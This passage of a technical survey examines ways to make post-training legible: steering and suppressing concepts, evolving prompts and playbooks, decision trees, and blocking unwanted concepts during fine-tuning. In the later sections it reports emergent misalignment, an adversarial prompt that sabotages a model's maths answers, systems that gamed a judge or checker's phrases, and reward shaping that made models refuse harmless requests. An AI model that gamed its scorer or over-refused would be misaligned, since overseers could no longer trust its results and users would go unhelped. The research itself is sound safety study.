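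This comparison is well matched, and it shows that learning to respond to steering barely reduced capability. It does not measure the bottleneck's effect on capability, because both versions had a bottleneck.

The averages somewhat overstate how well steering works, because a method can score well on both averages if it puts the concept into some answers and writes good text in others. For the final mid-trained model, the harmonic mean of the two average scores was 1.148, but it was 0.963 when Madsen and colleagues calculated it for each answer and then averaged the results.

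*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports an earlier test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts per concept. Steering the base model raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, still less than half the maximum, and lowered average quality by 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371.

### Suppressing concepts in place of safety training

A company could also use the concepts to remove behaviour, which might spare it some fine-tuning. Subtracting a concept's contribution from every logit suppresses the concept, but it also raises any logits the concept had been lowering. When Madsen and colleagues did this with a concept about academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their method therefore subtracts only the positive contributions. If a concept adds 2 to the logit for "journal" and −1 to the logit for "problem", suppression at full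 strength lowers "journal" by 2 and leaves "problem" unchanged. The method also pushes the activations away from the concept's direction in the earlier layers.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tested whether this kind of control could replace safety training. The test used prompts about subjects such as weapons, chemical agents and self-harm from WildGuard, a safety dataset. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, gave harmful answers to 80% of them. Guide Labs then tried two interventions. One suppressed the concepts active in harmful answers. The other copied the pattern of concept scores from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed it on the model's responses. Harmful answers fell to 29%.

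Guide Labs reports that this had a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. But the fine-tuned model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is between two networks with different pretraining. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B on the same examples would have been a better test.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns harmless requests. Imposing the concept scores of a refusal should produce a refusal whatever the user asked, so a developer would need a way to decide when to impose them. Guide Labs gives no benchmark scores with the interventions on, and no refusal rate for harmless prompts such as the one Wang and colleagues measured for SAILS. The fall from 80% to 29% shows that the concepts can stop many harmful answers, but it is unknown how many useful answers they would also stop.

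## Writing the learned change as text or rules

Guide Labs needed access to the inside of the network to suppress and impose concepts. A developer can instead freeze the weights and put the whole learned change in text that the model reads before every request. How much capability this approach loses depends heavily on the reinforcement-learning run it is compared with. Evolved prompts outperformed a weak run but recovered only about 40% of the gain from a much longer one.

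### How a prompt evolves

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated the writing. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) needs some example tasks, a scoring rule and a limit on the number of rollouts, each of which is one attempt by the model at one task. It then repeats five steps until it reaches the limit:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first holds only the developer's original.
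2. Run the model with that prompt on three training tasks. Record its reasoning, its tool calls, its scores and any comments from the scorer, such as an error message.
3. Show this record to a language model and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the same three tasks with the new prompt, and discard it if the score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, test the new prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

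At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

One of the systems that Agrawal and colleagues improved is designed to answer questions that require two searches of Wikipedia. The original prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query. The evolved prompt was a page of advice on looking for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Someone with no training in machine learning could judge whether that advice is sensible.

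The "Pareto" in the name refers to how GEPA picks a prompt in step 1. Suppose prompt A solves seven of ten validation tasks, and prompt B solves only five, including two that A fails. A search that always built on the best prompt would drop B and lose whatever in B helped with those two tasks. GEPA keeps any prompt that is best on at least one task, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and more often picks prompts that lead on many tasks. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on four tasks, this raised the average gain from 6.1 points to 12.4. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little difference and went back to the simpler rule of building on the best prompt.

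### Prompts against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. Both started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
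| IFBench (obeying output constraints) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (hiding private details from another model) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

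The average recovery fraction is 261%, so on these numbers the legibility tax is negative. The paper's headline claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompt. Over the whole budget, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO.

A recovery fraction that high suggests something was wrong with the unconstrained run. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. It trained a rank-16 LoRA for 500 steps and accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each weight update. If both figures count the same kind of step, GRPO updated the weights only 25 times. LoRA was probably not the problem, since GEPA had a similar lead on a simpler version of HoVer when GRPO trained all the weights.

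The two methods also learned from different information. After a failed search, the model that rewrote GEPA's prompts received feedback naming the documents still missing, while GRPO received only a score. The comparison therefore tests richer feedback as well as readable text, and a weight-training method that used the same feedback might have done better than GRPO.

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, trained the same model for much longer. On CodeIO, a task in which a model predicts a program's output, their reinforcement-learning run had used about 280,000 rollouts by the point of comparison, nearly 12 times GRPO's budget in the earlier paper. The team includes Agrawal, so it had no obvious reason to run GEPA badly.

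| Task | Start | GEPA prompt | Reinforcement learning | Legibility tax | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 | 11.2 | 40% |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 9.6 | 44% |

These are the best available estimates of how much capability is lost by writing the change as a prompt, although they cover one model and two tasks. They also suggest that GEPA's earlier advantage came from learning quickly, since a prompt can be ahead after few rollouts but training the weights overtakes it after many.

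Tiwari and colleagues mainly wanted to combine the two. Their method alternates between evolving a set of prompts and training the weights with those prompts in place. It beat reinforcement learning alone, scoring 43.7 on CodeIO and 22.9 on HoVer-hard. Evolving a prompt once and then training the weights scored 41.5 on CodeIO, level with reinforcement learning alone, apparently because the weights eventually learned whatever the prompt had supplied.

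The combined method scores higher but is not fully readable, because it also changes the weights. In a separate test on HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored 11.6 without the evolved prompt, the prompt scored 10.6 on the original weights, and the two together scored 21.2. The prompt is also specific to the trained weights. When Tiwari and colleagues replaced it with a prompt evolved for the original model, the score fell to 17.9. A reviewer who approved the prompt would have checked only part of what the model learned, and the prompt works differently once the weights change.

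### Skills that do not fit in a prompt

On competition mathematics, the combined method raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues explain this by saying that the starting model for this experiment was poor at following instructions and so got little from any prompt. If so, the result doesn't show that mathematical skill can't be put into words.

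Models that follow instructions better do gain from prompts in mathematics. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) reran GEPA with two newer models on 250 MATH-500 problems. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from giving complete answers in a form the scorer could read. This kind of format effect also inflates recovery fractions for small weight updates. Giummarra and colleagues did not train any weights, so their results can't be used to measure the legibility tax.

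They found no gain on HotpotQA, where GEPA had earlier added 20 points. Their version gave the model ten paragraphs containing the answer, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' system had to find the documents itself, so this isn't quite a failed replication. The advice evolved for that system was mostly about searching, so it would have helped little here.

Their results also show how a prompt search can fool its developer. A search that tests many prompts on the same validation tasks and keeps the best will find an apparent improvement even if none of the prompts is better. The expected size of this false gain is roughly

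$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where $k$ is the number of prompts tested, $n$ the number of validation tasks and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the old one's. In DeepSeek's HotpotQA run, with nine prompts, 100 tasks and $\sigma = 0.181$, it comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's validation gain was 1.3 points, and on new questions the score fell by 0.8. SkillOpt, a related method that edits a file of written skills, did worse on Qwen. It improved the validation score from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the test score by 3.2 points. A legibility tax calculated from validation scores would therefore look too small.

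Some behaviour may be impossible to teach through instructions. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to search for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did. After about 8,000 evaluations, the search had not found a prompt better than the original. It is easy to instruct a model to approve less often, but much harder to specify which users deserve approval. A model may learn this distinction better from many examples than from a written description.

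However, a failed search does not prove that no good prompt exists. *GFlowPO* (2026) used a different search method and scored 95.3 on a simple task with lists of letters, compared with 77.0 for GEPA. On hard competition mathematics, *p1* (2026) found that GEPA barely improved on the untouched model and that its prompt contained memorised training material, while a prompt optimised on a few well-chosen problems made clear gains. Part of the 11.2-point shortfall on CodeIO may also come from GEPA's search method rather than from the restriction to text.

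### Keeping a playbook of lessons

GEPA's rewriter can replace the whole prompt at each step, which becomes riskier as the prompt grows. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of another method in which the model's notes had reached 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

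Their method, ACE, instead keeps a playbook of short, separate entries. In three separate roles, a language model attempts a task, draws lessons from the attempt, and turns those lessons into new entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the model marked it as helpful or harmful. Because the code changes only individual entries, one bad rewrite can't erase the rest of the playbook.

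Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps such as email, and on two tests that use financial documents. They used the same model in all three roles so that no stronger model supplied the lessons.

| Method | AppWorld average | Finance average |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE | 59.4 | 81.9 |

ACE also used a quarter as many rollouts as GEPA on AppWorld (357 against 1,434). Lists of lessons seem to suit tasks that depend on many small facts, such as the input format a particular app requires. Zhang and colleagues expect little benefit on a task like HotpotQA, where a short general instruction may be enough. Their main comparisons do not include weight training, so there is no $U$ to compare with the 17-point gain on AppWorld.

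Yu and colleagues reran both methods on the open model gpt-oss-120b and had one of two stronger models write the text. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, and τ-bench tests customer service.

| Method and writer | ALFWorld | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 66.9 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 52.0 |
| GEPA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4 | 38.0 | 27.8 | 75.4 |
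| ACE, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1 | 55.7 | 34.5 | 80.6 |
| GEPA, Claude Opus 5 | 95.8 | 52.9 | 32.5 | 82.9 |
| ACE, Claude Opus 5 | 89.7 | 61.2 | 33.4 | 61.7 |

ACE won on all four tests when Gemini wrote the text but lost on two of them when Claude did. Changing only the model that wrote the text shifted GEPA's score on the normal AppWorld tasks by 15 points. Some of what looks like learning from experience may therefore be knowledge the stronger model already had and put into the text. A fair weight-training baseline would need access to the same stronger model, for instance by training on its demonstrations.

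A playbook also depends on the quality of the feedback used to write it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the correct answers from one of the finance tests and let ACE learn as it went, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Yu and colleagues give the example of a shopping site whose purchase button is temporarily broken. A model reflecting on the failure may write a rule that the agent should find some other way to buy things, and the rule remains after the button is fixed. Their remedy skips tasks whose failures look uninformative and shows the rewriter earlier successes on the same task. With Claude as the rewriter, it raised GEPA's score on the AppWorld challenge tasks from 32.5 to 46.4.

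### Decision trees and programs

Unlike a prompt, a decision tree does not need a language model to interpret it. Each branch compares one feature of the input with a fixed value, and each path ends in an action, so anyone can work through the tree by hand and get the same result as the computer.

Reinforcement learning researchers were extracting decision trees from neural networks well before they evolved prompts. The best-known method is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It starts with a trained network, called the expert. VIPER collects situations by letting the current policy act, labels each with the expert's choice, and trains a tree to predict those labels. A tree that makes mistakes ends up in situations the expert would never have reached, so VIPER repeats these steps several times and keeps the best tree.

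Some mistakes matter more than others, so VIPER samples each situation $s$ in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

as *MAVIPER* (2022) explains. $V(s)$ is the total reward that the expert can expect from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward to expect if it first takes action $a$. If the expert expects 10 points and the worst action would still leave 9, the weight is 1. If the worst action would leave nothing, the weight is 10, and the tree sees that situation ten times as often. This lets a small tree spend its few branches where they matter.

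Even so, some trees are too large for a person to work through. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees were much smaller than those of an older method but not the best available for their size. A tree with five levels of branching has at most 32 leaves, while one with 15 can have 32,768. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the rules behind a single decision of a deep tree but could not carry out the whole computation. The same is true of the FSRL adapter.

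All these methods suit problems in which the input is a short list of meaningful quantities, such as position and speed. A tree that tested the words of a conversation one by one would need an impossible number of branches. The results are therefore weak evidence about language models, and they don't show how much capability a language model would lose by using a rule module in post-training.

For language models, programs are more practical in the code around the network, which calls tools and handles errors, than inside the network itself. Yu and colleagues mention Meta-Harness, which uses a language model to improve that code. Improving code can be harder than improving a prompt, because a small mistake can stop a program from running. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a version of GEPA that rewrote code produced no valid candidates in the first phase of training. But working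 code can block an agent from deleting a file until someone confirms, while a prompt can only instruct the agent to get confirmation first.

### When the model reads a rule but does not follow it

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. The resulting prompt still gave the task and the answer format correctly, but it also included statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is very long and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most of its answers, the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of replacing it with a number. A reviewer would have thought the additions odd but could hardly have predicted this failure, because the computation that turns a readable prompt into behaviour still takes place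 in the same opaque network.

Readers can also understand a learned instruction without seeing its purpose. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a defect-finding system whose written reasons were judged by another model. One change to the prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system had adopted the vocabulary the judge rewarded. Its precision at identifying defects did not improve. An instruction to use certain technical terms looks like good practice, so a reader would need to test the system on real defects to find out that it only raised the pass rate.

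The best argument for written updates may be that they can make it obvious when a model has learned to exploit the scorer, though they don't prevent it. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, GEPA's prompt for command-line tasks grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. Many of the new lines were lessons about single benchmark tasks, including the exact phrases that the automatic checker looked for in the output. Reinforcement learning on the weights could have taught the model the same tricks, but a reviewer would have had no text in which to find them.

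### What the text costs to produce, run and check

Written updates are cheap to train. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on evolving prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini across all six tasks. They could not have trained that model's weights, because OpenAI does not release them. Text can also be reused with other models, while a weight update fits only the model it was trained on. Prompts evolved entirely with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

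A learned prompt takes more compute to run than a merged LoRA, however. Once a developer merges a LoRA into the model's weights, it adds no compute to a request, but the model has to process a prompt every time. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a handwritten prompt from 358 tokens to 1,599 and improved two scores by 1.5 and 2.8 points. Over a million requests, that is 1.24 billion extra input tokens. A learned prompt can also lengthen the output. On MATH-500, GEPA's prompt made Qwen3.8-27B respond faster but use more tokens.

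Caching reduces the bill because the provider can store and reuse the processed prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of ACE's input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input cost by 82.6%. The running cost may therefore be modest for a company that serves one long playbook to many users. Very small weight updates, which nobody can read, are still cheaper to run.

Length also limits how much a person can check. A reviewer can read 195 lines in a few minutes, delete a suspicious one and measure the score again. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) produced texts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, the longest of which is about the length of a short novel. Every sentence in it would be readable, but a reviewer would also have to notice when rules fifty pages apart contradicted each other, then test which one the model followed.

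## Keeping chosen concepts out while the weights stay free

Sparse-feature adapters, concept bottlenecks and evolved prompts all force the learned change through readable parts. A developer who only wants to keep a model from learning one particular lesson can instead let training change the weights freely and use a readable direction to block that lesson. In the best-measured experiments, this lowered benchmark accuracy by about one point or not at all. But it blocks only lessons that someone has identified, and the rest of the update stays as unreadable as in ordinary fine-tuning.

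A loss of performance here doesn't count as a legibility tax, because the weights stay free. It shows how much performance an alternative to confinement gives up. If that loss is small, confinement has to offer something extra to be the better choice.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Researchers often test these methods on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow harmful behavior makes it behave badly in general. A model that learns to write code with security holes may start recommending self-harm when asked unrelated questions. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the effect appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and a single rank-1 LoRA is enough to cause it. The affected model can still refuse openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals may miss the problem.

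Repairing the model after fine-tuning only partly works. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty lowered the rate to 20.8% at best.

When a developer knows which behaviour to correct, improving the training data probably works better than any interpretability method. But a model might behave well in every test and badly once deployed, leaving the developer with no bad answers to learn from. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* for that situation. It uses no examples of the unwanted behaviour and does not change the training data.

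### Deleting a direction during training

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) starts with activations, collected either on the training data or on a fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts. Candidate directions in these activations come from an SAE or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. People then read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and mark the directions that look unwanted. In the insecure-code experiment, some of these directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.

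The developer then fine-tunes the model with the marked directions deleted from its activations. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, each activation $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - VV^\top\mathbf{h}.$$

If the one unwanted direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $(2, 1)$ has a component of 2 along it, and projecting out that component leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The same projection removes this direction from the training signal that flows back to earlier layers. Training therefore does not reward earlier layers for writing the concept at that point, and later layers cannot use it to fit the data. After training, the developer switches the projection off and runs the model normally.

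CAFT cut misaligned answers about tenfold with no loss on the training task, which was writing insecure code. The models still wrote vulnerable code but mostly stopped giving harmful answers elsewhere. Directions from principal components worked better than SAE features on both models, reducing misalignment 18-fold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct.

Casademunt and colleagues tested whether CAFT reduced misalignment only by making the model learn less of everything. They trained ordinary models on fewer insecure-code examples and found that the CAFT models were much less misaligned at the same level of code vulnerability. Directions that people chose by interpreting them also worked better than random directions or the largest ones, so the interpretation contributed to the result.

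In other experiments, every training example contained a misleading cue. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence's grammar, but in the training sentences the correct pronoun always matched gender stereotypes about professions. In another, each prompt held two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sport and grammar, and the model had to learn which to ignore. When the cue was reversed at test time, ordinary fine-tuning usually failed. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE features worked better than principal components in these experiments. CAFT failed when one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns, because the researchers could not find directions that separated such similar concepts.

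### Misalignment that comes back

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise unwanted features instead of deleting them, and they choose the features by experiment. They first fine-tune a model the ordinary way, so that it becomes misaligned, and list the SAE features whose activity changed most. They then steer with each one. A useful feature makes the original model worse when they push it one way and the misaligned model better when they push it the other way. The 20 best features go into a penalty that compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

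$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}},\,0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k,\,0)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, $K^+$ holds the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ holds those that fall. If a feature in $K^+$ has strength 2 in the original model and 5 in the new one, it adds 9 to the penalty. If its strength in the new model is 1 instead, it adds nothing. The method doesn't depend on feature labels, but the developer needs prompts that expose the misalignment.

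Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no side effects. A penalty 100 times stronger reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the features from the finance experiment when training on six kinds of bad advice and vulnerable code. At an intermediate strength, misalignment fell by 93% on average, performance on the intended task fell by a relative 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising 20 random features had no effect. The test set had only 29 prompts, and the experiment included no general benchmarks, so the 4% drop is weak evidence of how much knowledge or reasoning the model lost.

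All these results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the penalised one, so its return did not depend on changes to later layers. Restoring the original model's activations at the penalised layer removed the misalignment. It most likely returned through other directions at that layer or before it. A new search of the relapsed model found more features that could steer misalignment, and penalising these as well as the original set kept misalignment lower.

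This supports Goodfire's warning that a model with unrestricted weights will learn a blocked lesson in another way, though here that took more than one pass through the data. Confining training to readable components doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Ferrao and colleagues' adapter also learned through other features when they blocked the style features.

Stopping training earlier may prevent emergent misalignment with much less work than CAFT. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task, on average, before emergent misalignment appeared. In 71% of the affected runs, stopping in time avoided the misalignment completely while keeping at least 90% of task performance. CAFT offers a better trade-off, according to the same paper, but requires interpretability work on each new model. Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and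 a test that detects the misalignment, so more elaborate methods should have to outperform it.

### Constraining weights and features together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, address a related problem, in which a model loses its habit of refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. They argue that a defence has to constrain both weights and activations. Consider a layer that multiplies its input $\mathbf{a}$ by a weight matrix $W$. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $D$ and the input by $\mathbf{d}$, the product changes by

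$$(W + D)(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}) - W\mathbf{a} = D\mathbf{a} + W\mathbf{d} + D\mathbf{d}.$$

The last term is negligible when both changes are small. Freezing the layer's weights removes $D\mathbf{a}$ but leaves $W\mathbf{d}$, so a changed input can still alter the output. Keeping activations constant on a set of reference prompts removes $W\mathbf{d}$, but the changed weights can act differently on prompts outside that set.

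The argument against constraining weights alone applies to practical methods, which constrain only some layers or some directions of change. It would not apply if every weight stayed close to its original value, because a layer's input depends only on the prompt and the earlier weights, so the activations could not move far either.

Peng and colleagues' method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), collects the inputs $X$ that reach one matrix in each layer when the original model correctly refuses harmful prompts. It finds the directions in which those inputs are almost zero and restricts each weight update $D$ to them, so that $DX \approx 0$. For example, if harmful prompts produced inputs only along $(1,0)$, training could change only how the matrix treats $(0,1)$. A penalty also keeps SAE features linked to refusal near their original strengths on harmful prompts.

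Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, CWAC gave the lowest harmfulness scores of the defences tested, with little loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks. A developer can know that training has barely changed how these matrices respond to the chosen prompts, but not how it has changed their response to any other prompt.

### Supplying the trait in advance

Preventative steering takes the opposite approach to deletion. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. A persona vector is the average activation on answers that show a trait minus the average on answers that do not. The developer adds the unwanted trait's vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the activations already contain the trait during training, the weights need to change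 little to produce it.

Bhalla and colleagues treat this as one of four ways to "explain away" a concept. In their account of post-training, each quality mixed into the reward contributes a separate term. If annotators prefer accurate answers but also unintentionally favor answers with bold type, the developer wants to cancel the term for bold type.

Steering cancels it inside the network. Inoculation prompting does so in the input, by adding an instruction such as "Use emoji liberally throughout your response" during training and removing it afterwards, so that the model can attribute the emoji to the instruction. Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual tokens, that teach the concept. Reward shaping changes the objective directly. For preference training with DPO, the loss on one pair of answers becomes

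$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\big).$$

$\Delta_\theta$ measures how far training has already moved the model towards the chosen answer, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the concept's scores in the chosen and rejected answers. At the start of training $\Delta_\theta$ is zero. If the offset $\lambda(s^+ - s^-)$ is also zero, the pair updates the weights with a strength of 0.5. If the chosen answer has much more bold type and the offset is 2, the strength falls to 0.12, because bold type already accounts for most of the preference. A negative $\lambda$ would make the update for this pair stronger instead.

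Splitting the reward into separate terms assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. They often aren't in real preferences, and most of the failures Bhalla and colleagues report seem to result from this.

### Traits that the researchers planted

To test the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues added a trait to the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, such as formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence or a fondness for the word "goblin". They rewrote about 5% of the supervised answers to show the trait and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen answer showed it. The models learned the traits. The goblin model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions, and the formal one began its reply to a programming request with "Indubitably".

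Steering, inoculation prompts and reward shaping during preference training all reduced the planted traits substantially. Token filtering worked less well on traits like cheerfulness, which appear throughout an answer rather than in a few words.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew what they had planted and could generate as many examples of it as they liked. The resulting trait detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.96 (the maximum is 1) on held-out answers. A developer whose model has picked up a trait by accident has to notice it before building a detector.

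Removing hedging may also make a model overconfident. One model had learned to hedge nearly every sentence, and reward shaping removed the habit. When asked about a legal case involving false testimony and the prohibition of marijuana, the corrected model confidently named "United States v. Dudley and Stephens". The real Dudley and Stephens were shipwrecked English sailors tried for murder. One answer proves little, but a developer who suppresses hedging should check that the model still expresses doubt when appropriate.

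### Correcting real preference data

Bhalla and colleagues then used Dolci, the post-training data released with *Olmo 3*, whose preference pairs had made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. They scored each answer by how strongly its activations pointed along a refusal direction. For filtering, they dropped the 5% of pairs that most strongly favoured compliance over refusal. For reward shaping, they used the same scores to reinforce refusal. They repeated the experiment on four models, using a different preference dataset for Tulu 3 70B. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is the average over 17 tasks, mostly mathematics, logic and exam questions.

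| Model and training | Benchmark accuracy | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary DPO | 43.4 | 21.7 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, filtering | 42.9 | 15.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward shaping | 42.5 | 4.0 | 84.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, ordinary DPO | 62.9 | 13.2 | 98.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, filtering | 63.3 | 5.8 | 93.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reward shaping | 64.0 | 1.4 | 80.4 |
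| Olmo 3.1 32B, ordinary DPO | 69.8 | 14.3 | 100.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, filtering | 68.8 | 5.1 | 97.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reward shaping | 68.9 | 3.4 | 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B, ordinary DPO | 62.3 | 19.7 | 97.6 |
| Tulu 3 70B, filtering | 62.2 | 5.0 | 94.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B, reward shaping | 63.1 | 0.3 | 85.6 |

Ordinary DPO raised accuracy by 3 to 12 points over the supervised models. Filtering and reward shaping each changed that accuracy by at most about one point in either direction, so they caused almost no loss of accuracy on these benchmarks.

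The last column shows that Olmo 3 7B left about a fifth of harmless requests unanswered after reward shaping, compared with 2% after ordinary DPO. On three of the four models, reward shaping also led to fewer harmless requests being answered than before preference training. Bhalla and colleagues consider it the most effective method, which is true if harmful answers matter most. Filtering seems better for a general assistant, at least on the three larger or newer models, where it removed more than half of the harmful answers and left at least 93% of harmless requests answered. The benchmarks also don't test open-ended writing, where the FSRL adapter did worst.

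Steering gave mixed results. The original version pushed chosen answers away from refusal so that the model would have to learn refusal more strongly. On Tulu 3 70B, this lowered harmful answers only from 19.7% to 17.9%. It also made the refusal direction less effective for controlling the trained models, apparently because their weights had adapted to counteract the push. A version closer to preventative steering added the refusal direction to the *rejected* answers, so that the model would learn less from the data about avoiding refusals. It reduced harmful answers to 8.8%, with 98.8% of harmless requests answered and accuracy of 62.4%. This is the best evidence here that the preventative approach need not reduce benchmark scores, though it comes from a single model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their own penalty gave a better trade-off than preventative steering on emergent misalignment.

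Formatting was harder to control precisely. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, and counted each by searching the text. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, but suppressing one type of formatting usually suppressed the others too. A detector trained to find bold type mostly detected heavy formatting in general. Using SAE features was more selective but less effective. One feature may respond to bold type in web text and another to bold type in scientific documents, so blocking only one suppresses bold type only partly.

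Narrow behaviours mostly persisted despite the interventions. After ordinary DPO, the number of invented web links in answers to 100 sensitive questions rose from 37 to 412. The best intervention, which removed training answers containing links, lowered it to 354, undoing 15% of the increase. The share of benchmark questions whose source the model could name rose from 8% to 25%, and reward shaping lowered it only to 23%. Filtering barely affected the model's habit of writing dubious fan fiction, probably because the earlier supervised data contained many more examples of it. General sycophancy was also hard to reduce with reward shaping. A stronger setting lowered benchmark accuracy without making the model less sycophantic than it had been before preference training.

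### Lessons that nobody thought to block

A developer who already knows which concept to block, and has many examples of it, gains little from confining the whole update to human-readable components. Filtering 5% of the preference data is simpler than building a sparse adapter, and the resulting model can still write.

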